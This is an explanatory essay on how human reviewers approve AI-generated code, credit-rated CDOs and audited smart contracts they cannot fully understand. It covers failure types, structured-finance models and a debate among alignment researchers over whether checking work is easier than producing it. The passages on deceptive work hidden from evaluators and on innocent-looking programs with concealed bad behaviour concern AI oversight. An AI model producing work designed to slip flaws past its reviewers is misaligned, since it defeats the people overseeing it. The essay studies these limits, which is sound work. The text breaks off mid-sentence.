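# Human approval of AI-generated code, contracts and designs that reviewers cannot fully understand

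## What a reviewer's approval is meant to establish, and four ways it fails

Sign-off is a decision by a named person or body to let others use, sell or deploy a finished piece of work. An engineer signs off a bridge drawing, a law partner signs off a contract, and a programmer approves a colleague's change before customers receive it. The work under review, here called an *artifact*, may be a program, a security, a contract or a design. AI systems now produce a large share of the artifacts that programmers approve, and some of those that lawyers and engineers approve, often faster than anyone can read them.

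Even before AI, reviewers approved complex work that had serious flaws. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies gave their top grade to many securities that later collapsed, which were built from layers of other securities. More recently, thieves have emptied programs that hold money on a blockchain after outside experts had reviewed and approved the code. If a reviewer could not have found a flaw, their approval is little evidence that the flaw is absent.

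### The parts of an approval

Suppose an electrician rewires a house. The electrician is the maker and the wiring is the artifact. An inspector, the reviewer, compares the wiring with a standard, here the local wiring code. A family that knows nothing about electricity then buys the house, relying on the inspector's certificate.

An electrical inspector's certificate is evidence that a family's wiring is safe only because the inspector would probably have withheld it if the wiring were bad. Suppose one artifact in ten has a serious flaw, and a reviewer approves every sound artifact and stops four out of five flawed ones. Out of a hundred artifacts, the reviewer approves ninety sound ones and two flawed ones, so an approved artifact has about a 2% chance of being flawed, down from 10% before review. If the reviewer cannot detect the flaw at all, all hundred are approved and the chance stays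 at 10%. The approval is then no evidence about that flaw, though it may be strong evidence about others. Even when the inspection is worthless, a signature also gives the people relying on it someone to hold responsible.

The standard is the easiest part to leave out. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which only 14% said their organizations had clearly defined and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Without such standards, approval presumably means only that the reviewer thought the code was good enough at the time.

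### Four ways to approve the wrong thing

- A *comprehension failure* is a wrong approval that a reviewer gives because they could not work out how the artifact behaves. A tenant signs a lease in a language he cannot read.
- An *effort failure* is a wrong approval of an artifact that the reviewer could have understood but did not examine enough. A traveler ticks the box under the car rental terms without scrolling down.
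- An *incentive failure* is a wrong approval that a reviewer gives because refusing would have cost them something. A garage passes a taxi with worn brakes, since the taxi firm would otherwise take its whole fleet elsewhere.
- A *scope failure* is a sound approval of one part that people take as approval of a whole, including parts nobody examined. A plumber certifies the boiler, and the buyer concludes that the chimney is safe too.

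The paperwork looks the same in all of these cases, but they need very different remedies. More time would help the traveler. It wouldn't help in the taxi case, because the mechanic already knows about the brakes; someone else has to choose or pay the garage. The plumber's certificate only needs to state plainly what it covers.

Failures of effort and failures of comprehension are hard to separate, since the tenant could read his lease after a year of lessons and an expert with unlimited time could trace most programs. A workable test is to ask what would have made the reviewer refuse. If another afternoon of review would have been enough, the failure was one of effort. It was one of comprehension if a competent person would still have signed after any realistic amount of time. A failure can also have more than one cause. A reviewer whose income depends on approvals has little reason to learn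 how the artifact works, and outsiders can't easily tell that kind of ignorance from a real inability to understand.

### Ratings, audits and pull requests

A *mortgage-backed security* (MBS) pays its holders out of the monthly payments on a pool of mortgages. The bank that assembles the pool sells it in *tranches*, slices that absorb losses in a fixed order. Say a pool is worth $100 million, with a bottom tranche of $5 million, a middle one of $15 million and a senior one of $80 million. If the mortgages lose $12 million, the bottom tranche loses its full $5 million, the middle one loses $7 million, and the senior one loses nothing.

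A *credit rating* is an agency's letter grade for how likely a security is to make its promised payments. AAA, or triple-A, is the highest grade, and BBB is the lowest that counts as investment quality. The issuer of the security, rather than the investor who relies on the rating, normally pays for it.

Tranches below triple-A could be hard to sell. *The CDO Machine*, from the official US inquiry into the crash (Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 2011), describes how bankers responded by gathering BBB and A tranches from many MBS into a new pool and cutting that pool into new tranches. The product was called a *collateralized debt obligation* (CDO). Rating agencies graded most of it triple-A, reasoning that if one security in the pool went bad, another had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. They badly underestimated *default correlation*, the degree to which borrowers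 or securities default together. When the housing market turned, borrowers defaulted in large numbers in many regions at once.

The Commission describes one CDO, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, that bought into an A-rated tranche of a Citigroup MBS and junior tranches of many others. At least half of its own tranches rated below triple-A then went into other CDOs. A CDO that holds tranches of other CDOs is called a *CDO-squared*, and an error in the assumed correlation grows with each layer.

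It is hard to say who was reviewing these products, because several apparent approvals depended on the rating agencies' judgment about correlation. Michael Lamont, who had co-headed the CDO business at Deutsche Bank, told the Commission that it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' models used the right assumptions. Wing Chau, whose two firms managed CDOs, said that he had relied on the ratings and that their stability had lulled him.

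The Commission's chapter also contains evidence for two diagnoses, bad incentives and mistaken trust in models. Managers, underwriters, agencies and guarantors all collected fees based on the dollar volume of securities sold, which points to bad incentives. But Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS kept triple-A tranches for themselves because they believed their own models, and they took some of the largest losses. Firms that knew the securities were bad would hardly have kept them. This reasoning doesn't extend to individual bankers, whose bonuses depended on volume.

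A *smart contract* is a program that holds and moves assets according to its own rules on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in common. No person checks each transfer, so a bug can move money directly, and usually nobody can reverse a payment. Developers therefore often hire an outside firm to review the code's security before launch, which is called an *audit*. The developers pay for the audit, much as issuers pay for credit ratings. An audit covers only particular files in a particular version. Code added later has not been approved, though users who see the auditor's logo on the website may assume it has.

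In ordinary software teams, programmers mostly review each other's work. A programmer who wants to change a shared code base opens a *pull request*, which colleagues approve, reject or comment on. After approval, the change merges into the code base. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang et al., 2026), about the team behind Anthropic's coding agent, says that review serves both to find faults before release and to spread an understanding of the code through the team. These purposes are connected, since a team that stops reading its own changes will be worse at judging the next one.

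### How much code AI now writes

AI generates 75% of new code at Google, and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. The share was 25% in October 2024. Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, says in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that AI writes about 80% of all the company's merged code. For Claude Code's own code base, the share is about 90%. In January, Nolan (2026) reported in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that some engineers said AI wrote all of their code.

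The volume matters more to a reviewer than the share. Anthropic merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September (Anthropic, 2026). Reading 30,000 changes for ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or a full eight-hour day for 625 people.

The tasks that agents can take on are also getting longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates an agent by its *time horizon*, which is how long a task would take a human expert if the agent should succeed at it with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this measures difficulty, not running time; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent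 models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year. If the work-week figure uses METR's usual 50% mark, an unchecked piece of work of that size is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Models do less well where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated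 from benchmarks with internal data on real work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

None of this makes the reviewer's job easier. METR's original task suite consists of tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Models are weaker at tasks that can't be marked this way, and human approval may be the main check on those.

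### Volume and difficulty

Reviewers now have more to read in the same hours, which makes effort failure more likely. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that customers say their developers are stretched thin and many pull requests "get skims rather than deep reads". The post announces an automated reviewer meant to catch what skimming misses.

Difficult material makes comprehension failure more likely. A larger artifact has more parts that can affect one another. Ten components make 45 possible pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. A reviewer puzzled by human-written work can at least ask whoever made it why a line is there, but when an agent wrote it, there may be no person who knows. Difficulty also compounds the time pressure on reviewers, because hard material needs more time per page and they have less time for each page.

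Some evidence suggests that reviewers push back. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different dates. After agents arrived, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. On average, then, these reviewers were not approving everything automatically, but the averages don't show whether the extra time was enough.

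In the survey Kerner describes, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. "Very confident" is a high bar, so the other respondents may still understand AI-generated changes reasonably well.

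A team may not need anyone who understands all of its code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, no one keeps a complete mental model of the Claude Code code base. By Wang's figures, merged pull requests there more than doubled between June and September 2026, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. This is evidence that a team can cut back on human reading without an immediate rise in visible faults. But a team reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, so a flaw that nobody understands can last a long time without disturbing a steady record like the one that reassured Chau.

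### What different kinds of evidence can show

Identifying which failure lay behind an approval usually takes more than one kind of evidence. A mathematical model can show that some flaws are out of reach for any reviewer with limited time, but not that a particular analyst missed a particular flaw for that reason. Interviews give more direct evidence of what reviewers knew and how long they had. They can be biased, though, because after a disaster it is more comfortable to say that nobody could have understood the work than to admit being paid to approve it. Courts and official inquiries are the best source on incentives because they can compel people to hand over emails written before anyone knew the outcome. However, they mostly examine disasters, so they have few successful reviews to compare.

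Case reports on drained smart contracts share that weakness, but they are useful for questions of scope, because an investigator can often establish whether the auditors examined the faulty lines. Statistics also cover contracts that were not drained, so they can provide rates, such as how often audited code still loses money. Selection makes these rates hard to interpret, because careful developers may be more likely to buy an audit, and their contracts might have been safer even without one.

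Field observers can see what reviewers open and skip in real work, but they seldom know how many flaws the reviewers missed. Experimenters can count the missed flaws because they planted them. They can also vary only the time allowed or the tools, which is the cleanest way to separate a lack of effort from a lack of comprehension. Incentive failure is much harder to reproduce in a laboratory because participants don't risk losing a client by withholding approval.

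## Models of how layers magnify errors and hide flaws

When securities are built in layers, a small mistake about the underlying loans can grow with each layer until it ruins a security that looked almost risk-free. Even if every buyer has the right figures for the loans, they can still miss bad ones that the seller has concentrated in a few products. Researchers have modeled both problems, and the models differ on whether a better reviewer would have helped.

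### Slicing two bonds

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) starts with two identical bonds. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. A bank pools them and sells two tranches, each with a face value of $1. The junior tranche pays only if both bonds pay, and the senior tranche pays unless both default.

If the two bonds default independently, both default with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. Both pay with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the junior tranche fails 19% of the time. Larger pools protect more of the money. With three bonds and three tranches, the senior tranche fails 0.1% of the time, the middle one 2.8% and the junior one 27.1%, so two-thirds of the money is in securities safer than the bonds behind them.

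A 19% chance of failure will put off cautious investors, but the bank can reuse the junior tranche. It pools that tranche with an identical one from another pair of bonds and divides the pool into senior and junior tranches again. The new senior tranche fails only if both of the old junior tranches fail, and the probability of that is 0.19 × 0.19, or about 3.6%. This is a simple CDO-squared. Its senior tranche is safer than any of the four original bonds, although it consists entirely of claims riskier than those bonds.

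All of these figures assume independence. If the two bonds always default together, the first senior tranche fails 10% of the time, just like a single bond, and the slicing has achieved nothing. For the cases in between, Coval and colleagues measure the default correlation ρ as

ρ = (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)),

where p is each bond's chance of default and q is the chance that both default. The senior tranche fails exactly when both bonds default, so q is also the senior tranche's chance of failure. With p at 10%, q works out at 1% + 9% × ρ. An analyst who assumes independence when the true correlation is 0.2 will therefore report 1% where the right answer is 2.8%. The junior tranche becomes safer by the same amount, and the pool as a whole loses no more than before, on average. Correlation only moves losses from the junior investors to the senior ones.

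Someone who owns the whole pool can therefore ignore correlation when estimating the average loss. So can an agency grading a single company's bond, which was most of the agencies' work before CDOs. But grading a tranche requires an estimate of correlation.

### Forty pools

Coval and colleagues simulated a more realistically sized example, with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. They gave every bond a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and assumed that investors would recover half the face value of a defaulted bond. They set the default correlation at 0.20 within each pool and at zero between pools. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses up to 6% of the pool's value, the *mezzanine* (middle) tranche absorbed losses from 6% to 12%, and the senior tranche absorbed the rest. They then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a new pool and divided that pool into tranches at the same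 points.

They rated each tranche by comparing its simulated chance of loss with the rating agency Fitch's default rates for corporate bonds. The underlying bonds were rated BB+, just below investment grade. The mezzanine tranches received BBB−, the bottom of the BBB range. The mezzanine CDO-squared tranche, backed entirely by those BBB− tranches, received AAA.

The table gives the ratings that Coval and colleagues found when the bonds' true chance of default differed from the assumed 5%.

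| True chance of default | Original mezzanine tranche | Mezzanine CDO-squared tranche | Senior CDO-squared tranche |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | BBB− | AAA | AAA |
| 7.5% | B+ | BBB− | AAA |
| 10% | CCC | below the scale | AAA |
| 12.5% | CC | below the scale | B− |

An error of 2.5 percentage points lowers the bonds' rating only from BB+ to BB−, but it lowers the mezzanine CDO-squared tranche's rating from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, that tranche loses half of its expected payoff. Errors in the correlation have a similar effect. If the true correlation within each pool is 0.40, the same tranche should be rated B+.

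At the assumed default rate of 5%, the 40 mezzanine tranches lose less than 1% of their value on average, well below the 6% at which the mezzanine CDO-squared tranche starts to lose money. At 10%, they lose roughly 8% or 9%, which is in the middle of the range of losses that tranche absorbs. Pooling 40 independent tranches makes their average loss very predictable, which is what earned the AAA rating. But pooling only averages out bad luck in particular pools, not a wrong default rate that affects all 40 at once.

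Coval and colleagues chose their numbers to resemble typical deals rather than to fit any one market. Real CDOs were probably more fragile in at least one respect, because mortgages in different pools often came from the same regions and years, so defaults were correlated across pools as well as within them. Agencies also had little history from which to estimate default rates for *subprime* mortgages, those made to borrowers with weak credit. A CDO made of BBB-rated subprime securities is in effect a CDO-squared. An index of such securities from early 2007 fell from above 98 cents on the dollar to about 5 cents by August 2008.

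This fragility does not seem to have been beyond the reviewers' understanding. Anyone who could run the model with a default rate of 5% could run it again with 7.5%, given the computing time. In March 2007, the investment firm First Pacific Advisors questioned Fitch about its subprime model by telephone. Fitch said that the model assumed steadily rising home prices, as over the previous 50 years. If prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period, the model would "break down completely", and the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. The investors learned this from a handful of questions, without seeing the model, which suggests that at least the buyers who never asked had not made enough effort.

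Coval and colleagues think that agencies, regulators and investors failed to grasp how much the layers magnified errors. But they also quote an email in which a rating analyst complained that her firm's model missed "half" of a deal's risk and wrote that "it could be structured by cows and we would rate it." She understood the defect and expected the rating to go ahead anyway, which looks more like a failure of incentives than of understanding.

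Even a perfectly accurate rating would have given investors less information than many assumed, because it does not cover the conditions in which a security is likely to fail. A *catastrophe bond*, which stops paying after a natural disaster such as a hurricane, may have the same chance of default as a senior CDO tranche, but the tranche tends to fail in a severe recession, when the investor's other holdings are also losing money. Investors who took two AAA ratings as proof that two securities were equally safe to own were relying on the ratings for something they did not cover, which is a scope failure.

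### Bad loans that a buyer cannot find

In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2012) asked whether a seller with inside knowledge could still cheat buyers who, unlike the reviewers in that simulation, had the right default rate.

The starting point is the *lemons problem*, which the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. A shorter article by the same group, also called *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, illustrates it with used cars. A working car is worth $1,000, and one car in five is a worthless lemon that looks fine. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. Owners who know their car works won't sell at that price, so soon only lemons are for sale. Trade can continue if the owners of good cars need cash badly enough to accept $200 less than the car is worth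 to a buyer. Economists call this gap the *lemon cost*.

A CDO can shrink the lemon cost. Suppose a bank pools 100 mortgages. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1 million. The bank sells a senior tranche with a claim to the first $80 million and keeps the rest. If defaults are independent, the chance that more than 20 borrowers default is below one in a thousand, so the buyer hardly needs to know what the bank knows about each borrower. The bank also shows confidence in the loans by keeping the part that takes the first losses. The economist Peter DeMarzo proved that, in a model of this kind, the lemon cost of a single large CDO approaches zero.

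Large banks sold many CDOs at once, a case DeMarzo's proof does not cover. In Arora and colleagues' model, the bank's loans fall into classes, such as loans made in one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Every loan in a lemon class defaults, and each loan in a good class defaults with probability one half. The buyer knows these probabilities and how many lemon classes there might be, and can see which classes went into every CDO on sale, but only the bank knows which classes are lemons.

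If the bank spreads its loans among the CDOs at random, each CDO gets a few lemons and the senior tranches stay safe. A dishonest bank can instead give some of the CDOs more than their share of lemons, and those CDOs will fail far more often than buyers expect. A buyer could catch this without knowing which loans are bad, by noticing that some group of classes appears suspiciously often in some group of CDOs. Random mixing almost never produces such a pattern.

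Finding the pattern is the hard part. The portfolio can be drawn with one dot for every class and one for every CDO, and a line wherever a CDO contains a loan from a class. The buyer is looking for a set of classes and a set of CDOs with unusually many lines between them, which is a version of the *densest-subgraph problem* in computer science. Checking every possible group of classes would take too long. Even with only 100 classes, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups of 20, and a computer that tested a billion groups a second would need about 17,000 years. Faster methods exist, but computer scientists believe that for some hidden patterns no method stays practical as the portfolio grows.

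Arora and colleagues proved that, if this belief is right, no buyer with realistic computing power can reliably tell a rigged portfolio from an honest one, although a buyer with unlimited computing power could. Approving a rigged portfolio in this model is a comprehension failure in the strictest sense, because no realistic amount of extra time would have changed the decision.

The lemon cost depends on the product. For ordinary sliced CDOs with 100 loans in each class, it is roughly ten times higher for a real buyer than for one with unlimited computing, ignoring constant factors, but still below the cost of selling the loans directly. For a CDO that pays either in full or not at all, the real buyer may be worse off than with no CDO. The gap between the two buyers is widest for an all-or-nothing CDO-squared, where the lemon cost is close to zero for the unlimited buyer and close to the entire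 promised payment for the real one.

The commentary *Complex Financial Products* points out that buyers who know their own limits won't be fooled, but they will distrust everyone. Arora and colleagues give a numerical example of what this distrust costs a seller who values a dollar of loans at 90 cents because cash is more useful. If one class in ten is bad, a seller who offers the loans directly loses about 6.2% of the portfolio's lemon-free value. Selling one big CDO instead cuts the loss to 1%. Selling many CDOs loses 2.3% if buyers have unlimited computing power and 8.5% if they don't, compared with 9% for keeping all the loans. An honest seller has no known simple way to prove that a portfolio is clean, and in some versions of the model, a buyer who has already lost money can't prove that the portfolio was rigged.

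### What the theorem assumes

The theorem depends on an unproved conjecture about finding hidden patterns in random graphs. The conjecture was consistent with the best algorithms known in 2012, but *Complex Financial Products* warns that it could be false. The conjecture is also a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, which says that some problems can't be solved quickly even though a proposed answer can be checked quickly.

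The theorem also describes how difficulty grows as portfolios become very large, but it gives no running time for a deal of a particular size. Keith Irwin raised this in the comments on *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, and added that an approximate price might be good enough for a buyer. Boaz Barak, one of the theorem's authors, conceded that the group had not thoroughly studied derivatives on the market, but replied that real-world complications should make the problem harder. That may well be true of complications such as the timing of defaults, but it leaves open whether any actual portfolio was big enough to make the search infeasible.

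The model treats loan defaults crudely, since two loans either default independently or belong to the same class. Arora and colleagues show that their results also hold in a version of the *Gaussian copula*, the standard industry model of joint defaults. They assume that the seller gives all the CDOs the same structure and keeps the same fraction of each, but they could not prove that this is the seller's best strategy. But they also assume that buyers can see the whole portfolio, which makes the buyers' task easier than it was in reality, because real buyers saw much less.

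The most important assumption for the history of 2008 is that the seller knows which loans are bad and deliberately arranges them. Arora and colleagues do not say that this happened. They write that faulty pricing models are probably the right explanation of the crisis, and that market data could hardly settle the question, because trades were not public and the rigging can be undetectable. Their shorter article does recall the US securities regulator's allegation that Goldman Sachs and an investor who was betting against mortgages had worked together to pick particularly bad ones for a CDO called Abacus. But the buyers in that case did not know how the bank had chosen the mortgages, and telling them would have been enough to warn them, without their having to solve a hard search problem.

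Another reader of CITP's post suggested avoiding the search by letting the buyer choose which loans go into a CDO, or by having both sides use a random number generator that each can inspect. Arora and colleagues propose changing the product instead. A seller can rig an ordinary CDO with a fairly small excess of lemons, but some other payoff rules would require an excess large enough for known algorithms to find. The researchers have shown this only for their simplified market. Both proposals replace an inspection that nobody could carry out with a rule about how the artifact is made.

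### The case that checking is easier than making

If someone pointed out the suspicious classes and CDOs in a rigged portfolio, the buyer could confirm the pattern by counting lines, but finding them without help would take impractically long. Many plans for supervising AI systems assume that people can check work they could not have done themselves, so it matters a great deal how often work is this much easier to check than to do.

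Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, defended one such plan in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). AI systems would do much of the research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI act as people intend, and humans would evaluate the results. Leike argued that in many fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, shoppers can compare smartphones they could not build, and employers can judge their staff's work in a fraction of the time it takes to do. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds that a team needs years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but checking that the site works is quick.

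Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). Yet reviewing committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable reviewing than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, and committees can also agree because both overlooked the same mistake.

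He also lists exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than telling whether some scrambled data contains one. Work meant to deceive the evaluator may be much harder to judge than honest work. He is unsure about code that nobody dares to run before reviewing it, where he says rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

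### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the rule comes from a biased sample. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he points out that the problems people cite, such as solving equations or guessing passwords, belong to a class that computer scientists define by how easy the answers are to check. His counterexample is the task of writing a program that *halts*, or eventually finishes. This is easy to do, for instance by telling the computer to print a word and stop, but no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

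Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose views Wentworth was disputing, answered in the comments that a reviewer doesn't need to judge every possible program. A reviewer who can't tell whether a submitted program halts can send it back and ask for a clearer one. He compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile barely over six inches takes precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

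This is good advice for human sign-off, as long as the reviewer is free to refuse. If every refusal loses the reviewer a client, unclear work will get through. The advice also helps less in the market that Arora and colleagues describe. Sending a portfolio back achieves little there, because an honest seller can't produce a visibly cleaner version unless the two sides change the product or how they assemble it.

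Wentworth worries mainly about an opponent who searches for whatever the reviewer will miss. He argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost no one would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under such a penalty no one would be competent to write papers either. He said that people who delegate work only need a meaningful chance of catching fraud. The chance they need surely depends on how much harm a single miss can do. An employer who catches one false expense claim in three may deter most of the others, but the same detection rate would be far too low for a smart contract that can lose all its money in one irreversible transfer.

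They came closest to agreement on software security. Christiano accepted that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, because an attacker can concentrate on one spot while the defender has to cover everything. But he said that once someone correctly identifies a problem, it is usually easy to confirm. He had looked at results from a contest for innocent-looking programs with hidden bad behavior, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. An AI system that finds flaws could therefore help even a reviewer who would never have found them alone. Leike cites an early experiment in which such help led people to find 50% more flaws, on a task that wasn't especially hard for them.

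Wentworth answered that if some flaws were hard to recognize even after an explanation, people would mostly fail to notice them, so not having seen any proves little. Christiano responded that when a reviewer can't follow an argument that a program is vulnerable, the person making the argument can settle the matter by attacking the program. That seems right for code if there is a safe copy to attack, but it helps less with contracts, where a flaw may only be demonstrated in a lawsuit ten years later.

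### Stated properties and unstated flaws

Much of this disagreement comes from using the word "checking" for different tasks. A reviewer can check that a payroll program pays one employee the right amount this month by running it once and comparing the result with the contract. To check that it never pays anyone a negative amount, the reviewer has to consider every possible input. If the program takes two 32-bit numbers, testing all 2⁶⁴ combinations at a billion a second would take about 585 years, but confirming that a particular combination fails takes one run. Christiano's claim is about confirming such a failure, and Wentworth's is about ruling out all of them. A machine-checked proof can sometimes rule them all out at once, but only for a property that someone has stated.

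If the program always pays the right amount but also sends everybody's salary details to the wrong department, it will still pass both checks. A reviewer who asked where the data goes might find the flaw in a minute, because it isn't mathematically hidden, but more computing power won't help if nobody thinks to ask. Wei's Instagram example has the same gap, since a site can work properly for every visitor while leaking their messages.

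In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that unstated flaws are normal. He writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would probably find that it was bad in ways he had never thought about and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that customers don't look for. This is a stronger argument about approval than about whether checking is harder than making, which it fails to show because very few customers could build a better refrigerator. A person who signs off on work needs to find its serious flaws in the time available, even if making it would have taken longer.

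In his software example, an app developer hires a contractor, receives a large chunk of code, and wants to know whether it does what they want and whether it has security holes. Formal verification tools are meant to answer both questions, but they need a specification, and Wentworth says that writing one can take as much work as writing the code. Often the developer doesn't know what they want precisely enough to write one. A commenter added that writing code can be easier than validating somebody else's because a programmer can stick to methods they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever the other person chose.

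Testing the finished product doesn't always show which parts are flawed. Wentworth imagines a company where 100 people each build one part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and every part has to work. When the launch fails, the person who built the backup yellow connector still can't tell whether their part was sound, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project in itself.

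## What CDO analysts could afford to check, from interviews and documents

An investor is better off not buying a security that costs more to study than it will earn. Hardie and MacKenzie (2014) argue in *The Lemon-Squeezing Problem* that CDOs were such securities, and that investors bought them without doing the analysis. They drew on the offering documents that banks gave to buyers and on 104 interviews with 90 people, mostly in London and New York. Their argument applies even when the seller is honest and the buyer has all the information, because somebody still has to pay for the analysis, whereas Arora and colleagues' theorem depends on a seller who hides bad loans among good ones.

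### The return on each mortgage

Hardie and MacKenzie took a real MBS (the Citigroup deal that Kleros III had bought into), a real CDO (Kleros I) and a real CDO-squared (Timberwolf I, which Goldman Sachs marketed). For each one, they imagined an investor who borrows $100 million and puts it into the highest-yielding triple-A tranche. The investor's return is the difference between what the tranche pays and what the borrowing costs. They divided that return by the number of underlying mortgages.

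| | MBS | CDO | CDO-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin on the highest-yielding AAA tranche | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.30% |
| Yearly return on $100 million | $240,000 | $400,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Underlying mortgages | 4,507 | 352,000 | 19,600,000 |
| Return per mortgage | $53.25 | $1.14 | $0.07 |

The last two mortgage counts are estimates. The CDO could hold up to 88 securities, and Hardie and MacKenzie assumed 4,000 mortgages in each. The CDO-squared held tranches of 56 CDOs, and they assumed 350,000 mortgages in each CDO.

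From the MBS to the CDO-squared, the return rises about fivefold and the number of mortgages more than 4,000-fold. Each layer multiplies the number of mortgages by the number of securities in the new pool, but repackaging mortgages doesn't increase the interest homeowners pay. A new layer can offer its triple-A buyers a somewhat better margin because it starts from riskier tranches that pay more. Adding mortgages to the pool doesn't raise the return, since a $100 million investment then earns a smaller share of the interest on each one.

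The figure of 7 cents probably overstates the problem. If Timberwolf's 19.6 million mortgages were all different, they would be nearly half of all mortgages in the United States. Many are presumably counted more than once, and an analyst needs to study each only once. A sample of a few thousand loans can also give a fair estimate of the default rate in a much larger pool. A firm that has studied an MBS can reuse the results for every CDO that contains it.

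How much checking an investor could afford therefore depended heavily on its size. One bank paid $1.5 million a year for Intex, the main software for this work. At a margin of 0.24%, an investor needs $625 million of MBS to cover that bill, while one with $10 billion earns $24 million and can also hire analysts. Hardie and MacKenzie claim that the differences between the products are too large for better data to remove, though they don't claim that their figures are exact.

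### From minutes to overnight

Intex stores each deal's rules for dividing up payments. The analyst enters assumptions, such as a default rate, and the program calculates what each tranche would receive. One interviewee demonstrated a simplified run for a single MBS tranche. Entering the data took him about 20 seconds, and the calculation took another 30. His bank's own servers could do the calculation in under ten seconds. However, he would normally enter rates that changed from month to month, so a proper run took minutes.

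Each run of the model covers one scenario, so to find out how risky a tranche is, analysts use a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer picks default rates, interest rates and other inputs at random, runs the model, and repeats this many times. Interviewees said that a rough price needed 100,000 runs and decent risk measures needed a million. At ten seconds a run, a million runs would take one computer 116 days but a thousand computers only about three hours, so a large firm could analyze an MBS properly.

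To analyze a CDO, the analyst first had to choose sensible inputs for every MBS in the pool, which took skill and time. The software then ran each MBS and fed the results into its model of the CDO. One interviewee described starting a single scenario in the evening and reading the result the next morning. If a run takes eight hours, a million runs take more than 900 years on one computer, or most of a year on a thousand computers that share the work perfectly. None of the interviewees reported attempting a million runs. They typically ran their most likely scenario and a few bad ones, perhaps only three.

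John Thain, who lost his job at Merrill Lynch after the firm's heavy losses, gave a similar account. According to Finextra, he said that modelling one tranche of one CDO could take three hours on one of the fastest computers in the country. Citigroup's experience is more informative because the bank had good reason to hurry. In late 2007 it told regulators that it had left its triple-A CDOs out of its capital calculations, and the regulators told it to add them as soon as possible. This took several months because the bank had to work up from individual mortgages.

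Even a single run was a major undertaking for a CDO-squared, and one interviewee never bought them for that reason. Some CDO managers also agreed to buy tranches of each other's deals, creating what an interviewee called "circles". To calculate what the first CDO would pay, an analyst needed to know what the second would pay, which depended on the first. Another interviewee called the problem "completely intractable". A programmer can sometimes solve such a loop by starting with a guess and recalculating until the answers stop changing, but here each recalculation would have required another very long run.

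Even with more computing power, analysts could not have checked assets that a CDO did not yet own. Some CDOs kept buying assets for up to six months after investors had paid, and many managers could later replace assets within set limits, so investors were in effect approving a manager's future choices. Investors who bought CDOs in 2005 found that their managers had added weaker mortgages from 2006 and 2007.

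### Haldane's billion pages

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, measured the burden in pages. Haldane (2009), in *Rethinking the financial network*, said that an investor would need to read more than a billion pages to understand a CDO-squared fully. His table assumes 200 pages for an MBS prospectus and 300 each for those of a CDO and a CDO-squared. With 150 MBS in a CDO, its investor has to read 300 + 150 × 200 = 30,300 pages. A CDO-squared contains tranches of 125 CDOs, and for this case the table gives

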